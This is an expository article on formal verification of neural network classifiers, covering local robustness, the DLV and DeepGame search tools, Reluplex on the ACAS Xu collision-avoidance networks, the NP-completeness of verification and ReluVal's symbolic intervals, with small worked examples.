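# Formal verification of neural network classifiers: symbolic methods, abstraction-refinement, and operator, statistical and more complex properties

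## What it means to verify a classifier

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, computes a score for each of several classes and outputs the class with the highest score. Verifying a classifier means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long applied this kind of proof to hardware and security protocols. Researchers began applying it to neural networks once it became clear that even accurate image classifiers can switch their answer after a change too small for a person to notice. Marta Kwiatkowska's *Safety verification for deep neural networks* (2018) showed this effect on dashboard-camera pictures. After a change to a single pixel, the network that had won a traffic-light recognition contest classified red lights as green, in one case with 95% confidence.

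### Layers, scores and margins

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass in one direction from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Verification work usually uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the networks considered here, the output neurons have no activation function, and their sums are the scores. Training has fixed all the weights before verification begins, so the network is an ordinary but long formula. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) examines a medium-sized digit classifier with 600,810 parameters.

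Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, work with a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two classes, here A and B. With a constant of 1 added to B's score, which their version lacks, the formulas are:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- score of A = z₃, and score of B = 1 − 2z₃ − z₄

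For the input (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ are both 1, z₃ is 4 and z₄ is 1. A scores 4 and B scores −8, so the classifier outputs A. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If A is correct, the margin is 3z₃ + z₄ − 1, which is 12 for this input. The classifier's decision is right when the margin is positive, so most questions about its safety are about how low the margin can go.

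### Local robustness

How low it can go depends on which inputs count. The set of inputs over which a property must hold is the region, and it usually consists of everything within some distance ε of one given input x₀. Local robustness is the requirement that the classifier give every input in that region the same, correct class c. Writing s_j(x) for the score of class j at input x, the formula is:

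for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: s_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of s_j(x) > 0

The double bars stand for a distance, usually L∞ or L2. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|, so an L∞ region lets every pixel change independently by up to ε. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, √Σ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)², so an L2 region limits the total change across all pixels. The same ε can therefore allow very different changes under the two distances. For a 28 × 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an image at L∞ distance 0.1 from the original but at L2 distance 2.8. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both.

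Local robustness is one instance of a more general form of specification. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) defines a specification as a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs. Whenever an input meets the input condition, the network's output must meet the output condition. For local robustness, the input condition is "x lies in the region" and the output condition is "the margin is positive". A counterexample is an input that meets the input condition but whose output violates the output condition, and a single counterexample refutes the property.

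### Why testing cannot settle it

A test runs the network on one input, but the region contains infinitely many. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives this as the reason why standard testing falls short in safety-critical settings. Testing can fail even on the small network above, which has two inputs and four hidden neurons. In the L∞ region of radius 1 around (1, 0), a square with x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, B beats A only in a patch near the origin that covers about 1% of the square. A tester who tries 100 random points has a more than one in three chance of missing the patch.

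Checking every possible image is generally impractical, even though digital images take only finitely many values. If each of 784 pixels can stay the same, go up one step or go down one step, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or roughly 10³⁷⁴.

Adversarial attacks improve on testing random points by following the network's gradients towards a lower margin. They find counterexamples quickly when these are easy to find, but *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) states that a failed attack does not guarantee that the region is safe. Testing is still used because it takes little computation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) notes that testing works on state-of-the-art networks, whereas verification at the time could handle only small networks or give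 approximate answers.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and checks whether the network satisfies the specification over the whole input region. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives a verifier three possible answers: proved, refuted with a counterexample, or inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a real counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "inconclusive" is sound. Completeness is harder, because the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete and the known complete methods can take exponential time. Many practical tools therefore start with a fast, sound, incomplete check and run slower analysis only where that check fails.

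### A proof, a counterexample and a false alarm

The small classifier can produce all three outcomes, with the same starting input (1, 0) and an L∞ region of growing radius.

At radius 0.25, x₁ lies between 0.75 and 1.25 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ then lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so z₁ and z₂ are at least 0.5. That makes z₃ at least 2, and z₄ is at least 0 because it is the output of a ReLU. The margin 3z₃ + z₄ − 1 is therefore at least 5 everywhere in the square, which proves local robustness without running the network on any input.

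At radius 1, the square contains the origin. Every hidden neuron outputs 0 there, A scores 0 and B scores 1, so the classifier outputs B. The origin is a real counterexample, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on it once.

Radius 0.75 is the awkward case. Now x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.5 to 2.5, and so does x₁ + x₂. The two neurons that receive these sums are unstable, meaning that their input can have either sign within the region, and nobody can say in advance which half of the ReLU applies. A common remedy is to replace each ReLU by something simpler that never exceeds it. Since ReLU(z) is always at least z and always at least 0, the margin is at least

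3(x₁ + x₂) + 9(x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 12x₁ − 6x₂ − 1.

This expression is linear, so its minimum over the square is at a corner, (0.25, 0.75), where it equals −2.5. The simplified model therefore violates the property at that corner, but the real network does not. In the network, z₁ is 1, z₂ is 0, A scores 1 and B scores −1, so the margin is 2. The corner is a spurious counterexample, an input that violates the property in the simplified model but not in the network. *Counterexample Guided Branching* finds its spurious counterexamples in this way, by minimising a linear lower bound that the verifier has already computed for the margin.

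Running the network on (0.25, 0.75) shows that the alarm was false, but not that the rest of the square is safe. The rest can be proved safe by splitting the square along the line x₁ = x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the linear bound is at least 6x₁ − 1, and so at least 0.5. Where x₁ < x₂, z₂ is exactly 0 and the margin is at least 3(x₁ + x₂) − 1, which is more than 0.5. The classifier is therefore robust at radius 0.75, and the same two-part argument works for every radius below 5/6. At 5/6 the square reaches the point (1/6, 1/6), where A and B tie. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the distance from an input to the nearest change of class its maximal safe radius.

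A negative bound means that the region needs further checking. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, also with two inputs, the verifier's bound on the whole region is −2.1, and the candidate counterexample is spurious. They split the problem in two, get two more spurious counterexamples, and split again. Of the four resulting parts, two have a positive bound and need no further work, one gives another spurious counterexample, and one has a bound of −1.4 and contains a real counterexample.

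### The specification problem

Verification requires a formal statement of the property to be checked. This is easy to write for a sorting program, whose output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a car that must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in its front view. Formalizing that rule would require a mathematical description of every possible stop sign, including its position, shape, angle and colour, which the paper describes as extremely hard if not impossible.

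Huang and colleagues identify the lack of a formal specification as the main difficulty with image classification. Ideally, a classifier would agree with human perception, which they represent as a function f that assigns each image the label a person would give it. The network learns to approximate f from a finite number of examples. No one can write f out as a formula, and if someone could, there would be little need for the network.

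Local robustness avoids this problem by requiring much less. It starts from one image that a person has already labelled and assumes that all sufficiently close images look the same to a person. The correct label is then known throughout a small region, and whether the classifier agrees with it there is a precise mathematical question. The definition depends on that assumption, which the user makes when choosing the region. Kwiatkowska's slides list the open questions about this choice: what diameter the region should have, which norm should measure it, and which perturbations are acceptable.

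Local robustness is considerably weaker than correctness. A network that answers "stop sign" to every picture passes the local robustness check at every picture of a stop sign, at any radius. The check also covers only the neighbourhoods of labelled images. And pixel distance is a poor measure of the differences people see. Shifting a high-contrast picture sideways by one pixel changes nothing for a human viewer, yet it can change many pixel values by a large amount and so move the picture far outside a small L∞ region. Researchers use local robustness anyway because it is at least well defined. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) defends its use on the grounds that specifications of what a model should do are often impractical to formulate, but also calls for more expressive specification languages.

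A safety claim can concern one decision or the average over many. Learning theory traditionally measures a classifier by its risk, the probability that it misclassifies an image drawn from some distribution. Related robustness measures take the average distance from an image to its nearest misclassification. Huang and colleagues distinguish these statistical measures from the safety of an individual decision, which is their subject. The safety of a decision depends on one image and its region, not on a distribution. They add that averages over the input distribution are difficult to estimate accurately in high dimensions.

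A classifier can do well on a statistical measure and still not be locally robust. On the square of radius 1, the small classifier is right for about 99% of points, but it is not locally robust. The contest-winning traffic-light network reached 95% accuracy on images it had not been trained on, and Kwiatkowska's group reduced that to 0% by changing about three pixels per image. The drawback of requiring local robustness is that a single bad point in a huge region is enough to fail it. In a later talk, *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, Kwiatkowska (2025) describes a ban on all adversarial examples as too strict, but adds that averaging over the full input distribution does not suffice either.

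### The questions of 2017 and 2018

At the verification conference CAV in 2017, Huang, Kwiatkowska, Wang and Wu presented a method that covers the region around an image with a finite grid and searches it exhaustively. The method sometimes found adversarial examples within seconds, but they report that the complexity of verification is exponential in the number of features, which makes it prohibitive for larger images.

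They ask whether certain "notions of regularity", which the mathematician Stéphane Mallat proposed in his account of deep convolutional networks, "permit a symbolic approach". A symbolic method uses formulas to reason about whole sets of inputs. For example, the single bound 12x₁ − 6x₂ − 1 applies to every point of a square, whereas a grid search would have to check the points one at a time.

Huang and colleagues also ask whether "an abstraction refinement framework can be formulated" to improve scalability and performance. Abstraction-refinement means attempting the proof on a simplified model that over-approximates the network, so that it allows every behaviour of the real network and possibly more. A proof on the simplified model therefore also holds for the network. If the verifier instead finds a spurious counterexample, it makes the model more exact and tries again. Huang and colleagues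 knew that Pulina and Tacchella had applied abstraction-refinement to neural networks in 2010, but that method handled only six neurons, and they lacked a version that could handle networks of practical size.

Kwiatkowska listed "more complex properties?" as future work at the end of her September 2018 talk. *Verification of Deep Learning Systems* (Huang, 2017) had already listed "global safety", a guarantee beyond the surroundings of one image, as future work. In 2023 Kwiatkowska and Zhang wrote that existing methods could potentially support more complex properties but that researchers had done little to explore them, and they asked for robustness measures that reflect object movement or lighting conditions. In May 2025 Kwiatkowska still counted scaling to complex properties among the major challenges, and she wanted semantic methods in place of pixel-based perturbations.

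## Exhaustive search around one image: the DLV tool

DLV (Deep Learning Verification) is a 2017 program that starts from one correctly classified image, moves through the surrounding region in small steps, and runs the network after each step to check whether the class has changed. Huang and colleagues wanted a search that, unlike an adversarial attack, covers the whole region, so that finding no change of class would prove there is none. They also let the search take its steps on the outputs of a hidden layer, because deep layers are thought to separate the classes more cleanly than pixels do.

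### Manipulations and ladders

Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. In layer 0 these are the pixel values. DLV needs a region around this list in every layer it works on, and Huang and colleagues assume that a person would give everything in each region the same class. This assumption is hard to judge in a hidden layer, since nobody can look at 21,632 neuron outputs and say which digit they depict.

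A manipulation is an operator that maps one list of activations to another in the same layer. Huang and colleagues intend manipulations to represent effects such as scratches, bad camera angles and weather, and users can define their own. When DLV chooses manipulations automatically, each one adds a fixed step to some activations, subtracts it from others and leaves the rest unchanged. The old and new lists are opposite corners of a box that contains every list whose values lie between theirs.

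DLV applies one manipulation to the original activations, then another to the result, and continues until the next step would leave the region. Each such sequence is called a ladder, and together the ladders form a tree rooted at the original activations. The tree must be complete, meaning that DLV tries every manipulation at every node, and the boxes must cover the region. If the class stays the same along every ladder, the region has "0-variation", and Huang and colleagues call the network safe with respect to the manipulations.

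That result covers only the points DLV visited. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if the whole region has one class, no set of manipulations will find a change. Verification requires the converse, that if the search finds no change, the whole region has one class. Theorem 2 proves this for minimal manipulations. A manipulation is minimal if no intermediate point in its box has a class that differs from the class at both ends, so checking the two ends is enough.

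The two-input classifier from the previous section shows why this condition matters. With a starting input of (1, 0), an L∞ region of radius 0.9 and steps of 0.9, the grid has nine points. The classifier outputs A at all of them, with the lowest margin, 0.3, at (0.1, 0). But at (0.1, 0.1), which is also in the region, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.6. The manipulation from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0.9) has class A at both ends, but its box contains (0.1, 0.1). It is therefore not minimal, so 0-variation proves nothing about the region.

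Showing that a manipulation is minimal requires ruling out a hidden class change inside its box, which is the original problem on a smaller region. Huang and colleagues describe this as intractable for deep networks. In stored images, each pixel value has only 256 levels, so a search that moves one level at a time could in principle cover them all, but the paper calls such a search "exhaustive, albeit impractical".

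### Refinement from layer to layer

DLV therefore begins with coarse steps and makes them finer in deeper layers. If it finds no class change in layer k − 1, it picks a region in layer k that, mapped back, covers the region it has just searched. It also picks new manipulations such that a sequence of steps in layer k reproduces each single step in layer k − 1 and visits intermediate points that the coarser search skipped. By Theorem 3, safety with respect to the finer manipulations implies safety with respect to the coarser ones in the previous layer.

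DLV finds suitable regions and steps by solving a logical formula over real numbers with Z3, a solver that decides whether such formulas can be satisfied. Exact refinement produced steps too small for the search to be practical, so Huang and colleagues relaxed the requirement. A step in layer k − 1 need only end inside the box between two consecutive points in layer k, provided that those points are close enough together.

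The DLV paper's example is a network that separates the points above a curve from those below it. The network has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 neurons each and an accuracy above 99%. The region to check is a square around the input (3.59, 1.11) that extends by 1 in each direction. With a step of 1, DLV checks the centre and its eight neighbours. All nine have the same class, so the network is safe with respect to these manipulations, even though the class changes elsewhere in the square. DLV then moves to the first hidden layer, selects two neurons and lets their activations vary by 3.6 and 3.52. When the refined points are mapped back to the input plane, one of them has the other class.

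So the first answer was wrong about the square. Refinement exposed the error, but it is not guaranteed to do so in general. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm minimality in any layer, so a search that reaches the output layer without finding a class change does not prove that the class is constant throughout the region.

Working in hidden layers also creates false alarms. Kwiatkowska pointed out in her 2018 talk that the input region may contain no image that produces the activations in a counterexample. DLV computes backwards through the layers, using Z3 to invert the piecewise linear ones, and discards points that no image can produce. But if the user has set no region for the pixels, DLV accepts any image that produces the activations, however far it is from the original. DLV's main image experiments all start in a hidden layer, so "safe" there refers to a range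 of neuron outputs and does not translate into a radius around the image.

### The cost, and the assumption that reduces it

Each selected activation can go down a step, stay or go up a step. With d selected activations, and leaving out the case where nothing moves, there are

3^d − 1 manipulations at every point.

For two activations that is 8, as in the curve example. For the 150 activations that DLV selects in its handwritten-digit experiment, it is about 3.7 × 10⁷¹. The formula does not depend on the number of neurons in the network. According to the 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues, the computation needed by methods that encode the network as constraints grows with the number of hidden neurons, whereas for methods that manipulate the input it grows with the number of input dimensions. DLV can therefore run on very large networks, as long as it changes only a small part of what they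 compute.

DLV keeps d small by selecting only the activations furthest from the layer's average, on the grounds that they carry the most explicit information. It then divides these into disjoint groups, called features, which it treats as independent. In the image experiments each feature has five activations, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 manipulations per feature. For 150 activations there are 30 features and 7,260 manipulations, few enough to check on a laptop.

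Because DLV checks features separately, it can miss class changes that require several features to change together. Suppose the margin is 3, and changing either of two features alone lowers it to 1, while changing both lowers it to −1. Each feature passes its own check, but the classifier is wrong when both change. Networks mix their inputs in every layer, so there is little reason to expect real features to be independent in this sense. DLV recovers some combinations by changing features one after another. Its single-path search uses one fixed order, starting with the most prominent features. Its multi-path search tries different orders, but 30 features can be ordered in about 10³² ways, so in practice it can only sample them.

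### Results on image networks

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and it found adversarial examples for every image network they tried. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 handwritten digits, it changed up to 150 of the 21,632 activations in the first hidden layer, in steps of 1. Most images changed class after 100 or fewer activations were changed, and some after 30 or fewer. Finding an example took up to several minutes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, DLV changed up to 500 activations and took between a few seconds and 20 minutes per image.

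The traffic-sign experiment used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. It was the only main image experiment to use multi-path search. DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with 79% confidence. It took seconds to get a speed limit of 80 misclassified as 30, with 99% confidence.

The largest network was VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters and 1,000 classes. Its second layer has 3,211,264 activations, of which DLV selected up to 20,000, or 0.6%. In one case, 6,346 changes were enough to make the network classify a picture of a street sign as a bird house.

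These class changes are conclusive, but the reports of safety are weaker. On MNIST, with up to 40 changed activations, DLV passed through every layer to the output and reported the network safe. On a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, it reported safety for up to 125 selected activations, then found a class change to "truck" at 145. For a second street sign, it reported VGG16 safe for all 20,000 activations. All three results come from single-path search. They would be proofs only if the features were independent and the steps minimal, and there is no particular reason to think a step of 1 in a neuron's output is minimal. At best, DLV ruled out the combinations of fixed steps within one feature at a time, from the positions it reached along a single path. The paper's caption for the second street sign makes a weaker claim than safety, stating only that DLV "cannot find an adversarial example". Only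 the check of nine points in the curve example clearly covered every combination of its steps, and the square around those points was unsafe.

DLV performed respectably as an attack when Huang and colleagues compared it with two established methods on 500 random MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all pixels at once by a fixed amount, each in the direction that increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses derivatives to find a few influential pixels and changes those. DLV ran in single-path mode in the first hidden layer.

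| Method and setting | Images misclassified | Mean L1 distance | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, change of 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| FGSM, change of 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FGSM, change of 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DLV, up to 75 activations | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| DLV, up to 150 activations | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DLV, up to 450 activations | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| JSMA, change of 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
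| JSMA, change of 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, which can never be smaller than the L2 distance, so the figures must be averages over the pixels. They can be compared within the table but not with distances reported elsewhere. Where all three methods succeed on nearly every image, JSMA makes the smallest changes, followed by DLV and then FGSM. DLV took one to two minutes per image, about as long as JSMA took for each target class, and FGSM was much faster. On one image of a 7, multi-path search found an adversarial example closer than JSMA's, at an L2 distance of 0.14 against 0.17. FGSM and JSMA were not designed to prove anything, and DLV was not used to prove anything in this experiment.

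### Search as a game

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), from the same group, improves how the search chooses where to look. It treats the search for an adversarial example as a game in which two players take turns. The first player picks a feature of the image, and the second picks pixels within it and makes them lighter or darker. The game ends when the class changes or the image has moved too far from the original, and a class change close to the original earns a higher reward. The features come from SIFT, an older computer-vision algorithm that finds distinctive spots in an image without using a neural network. The method needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

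The full game tree is far too large to explore. Wicker and colleagues estimate about 1000²⁰ nodes for small images and 50000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs. They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which is common in game-playing programs. It grows a small part of the tree, plays random games from the new positions to their end, and uses the rewards to decide which branch to extend next. The search is certain to find the best adversarial example on the grid only once it has expanded the whole tree. In practice the program stops at a time limit or after a number of rounds without improvement, so it works as an attack without that guarantee.

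It was fast as an attack, with the search taking 0.3 seconds per image on the contest-winning traffic-light network. Changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values was enough to change the class. Wicker and colleagues report many such instabilities and say they had "not yet found a network that is safe".

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) extended the game into a tool called DeepGame. On 1,000 MNIST images with a ten-minute limit, DeepGame's attacks changed 6.1 pixels on average and took 4 seconds, while DLV's changed 13 pixels and took three minutes. DeepGame got these results with a search rule that does not provide the guarantee. With a stricter rule, it also computes a proven lower bound on the maximal safe radius, which is the distance to the nearest change of class.

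The guarantee replaces DLV's minimality with a condition that a program can check. Take a grid with spacing τ over an image with n values. Under the L2 distance, no point in a grid cell is further than r = ½τ√n from the nearest grid point. Now suppose that there is a known limit H on how much the margin can fall per unit of distance; H comes from the network's Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast its outputs can change. Between a grid point and its surroundings, the margin then falls by at most H·r. So if every grid point has a margin of at least H·r, no class change can hide between them. (The 2017 paper used a radius of τ/2 in L1 distance, which is too small: even in two dimensions, the centre of a cell is at L1 distance τ from each corner.)

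The grid must be very fine even for moderate values. For an MNIST image, n is 784 and √n is 28. If H is 10 and the lowest margin on the grid is 0.1 in confidence (both invented values), r may be at most 0.01 and τ at most about 0.0007, less than a fifth of one grey level. Wu and colleagues show that the time needed is exponential in n. For a fixed n, it is polynomial in the ratio of the region's radius to τ, with degree about n, so halving the spacing multiplies the number of grid points for an MNIST image by roughly 2⁷⁸⁴.

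The condition is also stricter than it looks. It can confirm that a region is safe throughout, but it cannot certify the distance to an attack inside the region. If the class changes anywhere in the region, two classes tie at some point, and the grid point nearest to the tie has a margin of at most H·r, so the condition fails except in an exact coincidence. Wu and colleagues present the condition as an error bound: where it holds, the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most r further away than the true nearest one.

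Wu and colleagues report the lower and upper bounds for one MNIST image of a 4. The nearest adversarial example that DeepGame found was at an L2 distance of 2.84. It could prove the image safe within a radius of 0.012, which is equivalent to changing a single pixel by about three grey levels. Each round of the lower-bound search took minutes at first and up to hours once the search tree had grown. The gap between the bounds widened when Wu and colleagues kept the number of rounds fixed but let the search change more of the image, from two features up to ten.

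## Symbolic constraints and intervals: the ACAS Xu aircraft networks

DLV's grid search could not rule out a change of class between the points it visited. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), presented at the same conference, introduced a verifier that uses the network's equations to check every point of a region at once. It is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. The paper applied it to networks with only five inputs, from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

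### Properties with physical meaning

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored these advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

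The other five quantities are the network's inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in all. It outputs scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, so negating every score gives the usual kind of classifier, which picks the highest.

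Because the inputs are feet, radians and feet per second, an engineer can write down what the network should do without a labelled example. Property 3 of the ten that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. Its input condition is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite
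- own speed at least 980 and intruder speed at least 960 feet per second

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. At these speeds the aircraft close the gap in less than a second, so that advice would be wrong. The input region is a five-dimensional box rather than a small neighbourhood of one input, and a proof covers every encounter inside it.

A specification can be wrong even for the ACAS Xu networks. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex reported violations in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. All ten properties concern a single advisory, so they do not establish whether an aircraft that follows the advice stays safe over time.

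### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex searches for a counterexample. For property 3, that is an input in the box for which the score of "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores. The input bounds, the four score comparisons and the weighted sums in every layer are all linear, and the 300 ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the problem.

Without the ReLUs, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, would determine whether the constraints have a solution. It keeps a current value for every variable and changes these values until all equations and bounds hold. When a variable is outside its bounds, the method moves it back and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can be adjusted within its own bounds to bring it back, the constraints have no solution.

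The obvious way to add ReLUs is to try both cases for each one, active (the output equals the input) and inactive (the output is 0). Each combination leaves a linear problem, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex postpones this case splitting by representing each ReLU with two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allowing their values to violate the ReLU relation.

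Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. The values entering the ReLUs are b₁ and b₂, and the values leaving them are f₁ and f₂. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, where y is the output. They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce a y between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0.

1. y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep y = f₁ + f₂ true, it also raises f₁ to 0.5.
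2. The first ReLU is now broken, because b₁ is 0 and f₁ is 0.5. Reluplex sets b₁ to 0.5.
3. This breaks b₁ = x, so Reluplex sets x to 0.5.
4. This breaks b₂ = −x, so b₂ becomes −0.5. The second ReLU still holds, since f₂ is 0.

Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex never had to try the active and inactive cases separately.

Repairs can also loop indefinitely, so when Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive, and searches each. The search must end because, in the worst case, Reluplex splits on every ReLU, and each fully split case is an ordinary linear problem.

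Two other techniques reduce the number of splits. Reluplex uses the equations to tighten the bounds on each variable, which often shows that a ReLU can only be active or only inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the rest. When a contradiction depends only on an early split, Reluplex also undoes all the later splits at once.

In a first test on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds each. Z3, the general-purpose solver inside DLV, solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases.

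The ten properties took much longer. Reluplex proved property 3 on all 42 networks it applies to, in 7.8 hours altogether. It proved property 1, an upper limit on the score of "clear of conflict" for distant, slow intruders, on 41 of 45 networks, after about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. The other four networks timed out. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large and covers almost the whole input space, also timed out on its single network. For property 8, Reluplex took 11 hours to find a real counterexample, an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Nested splits went no deeper than 69 on average for any property, far below 300.

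### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argue that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each clause joins three true-or-false statements with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with statements p, q and r, a single ReLU computes

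1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 if at least one is true. The network computes 1 − p for "not p", and its output is the sum over all clauses. With n clauses, the output reaches n exactly when every clause is true, so a verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches n has solved the puzzle.

But network inputs can be fractions. Setting p, q and r to 1/3 each also gives 1, although none of them is true. The network therefore needs an extra check that only 0 and 1 can pass. For a small ε, Katz and colleagues compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and require a result between 0 and ε. This wrongly accepts x = 1/2, which gives 0. The check should instead require a result of exactly ε, which only x = 0 and x = 1 give.

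*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs both halves of the original proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate, without showing that it can be written with few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the state of each ReLU, active or inactive. Fixing these states leaves a linear problem, which is solvable in polynomial time. They also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

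The result rules out a complete verifier that runs in polynomial time on every network, unless P = NP. It does not show that any particular network is hard to verify, and it does not rule out fast verifiers that sometimes answer "inconclusive". *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that some networks stay hard on average when a little random noise is added to every weight and bias, so their hardness does not depend on exact weight values. The proof relies on a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

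### Symbolic intervals: ReluVal

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which verifies a network without a constraint solver by computing a range for each neuron, layer by layer, and checking whether the output range satisfies the property.

The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which calculates with lower and upper bounds instead of single numbers. Take a network with inputs x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], two hidden neurons that compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and an output equal to the first minus the second. The property is that the output never exceeds 20. The first neuron lies in [11, 27] and the second in [5, 11]. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The output then lies in

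[11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22],

and the check fails. But the value 22 is impossible. It needs the first neuron at its maximum, where x = 6 and y = 5, and the second at its minimum, where x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic loses the connection between the two neurons.

A symbolic interval keeps track of how a neuron depends on the inputs by storing a linear expression in them. The output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. ReluVal inserts the input ranges only after this simplification and gets [6, 16], which is the exact range and proves the property.

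No single linear expression can describe the output of an unstable neuron. ReluVal keeps separate expressions for each neuron's lower and upper bounds. At an unstable ReLU, it replaces the lower bound's expression with 0. If the upper bound's expression can also be negative, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value.

A second small network shows how an unstable ReLU can reduce precision. The inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [4.5, 5], the hidden neurons receive 2x + 3y and x − y, and the output is again the first neuron minus the second. Since x − y lies in [−1, 1.5], the second ReLU is unstable, and the analysis replaces its symbolic expression with the range [0, 1.5]. The first neuron lies in [21.5, 27], so the computed output range is [20, 27], the same as with plain interval arithmetic. The true range is [21.5, 26].

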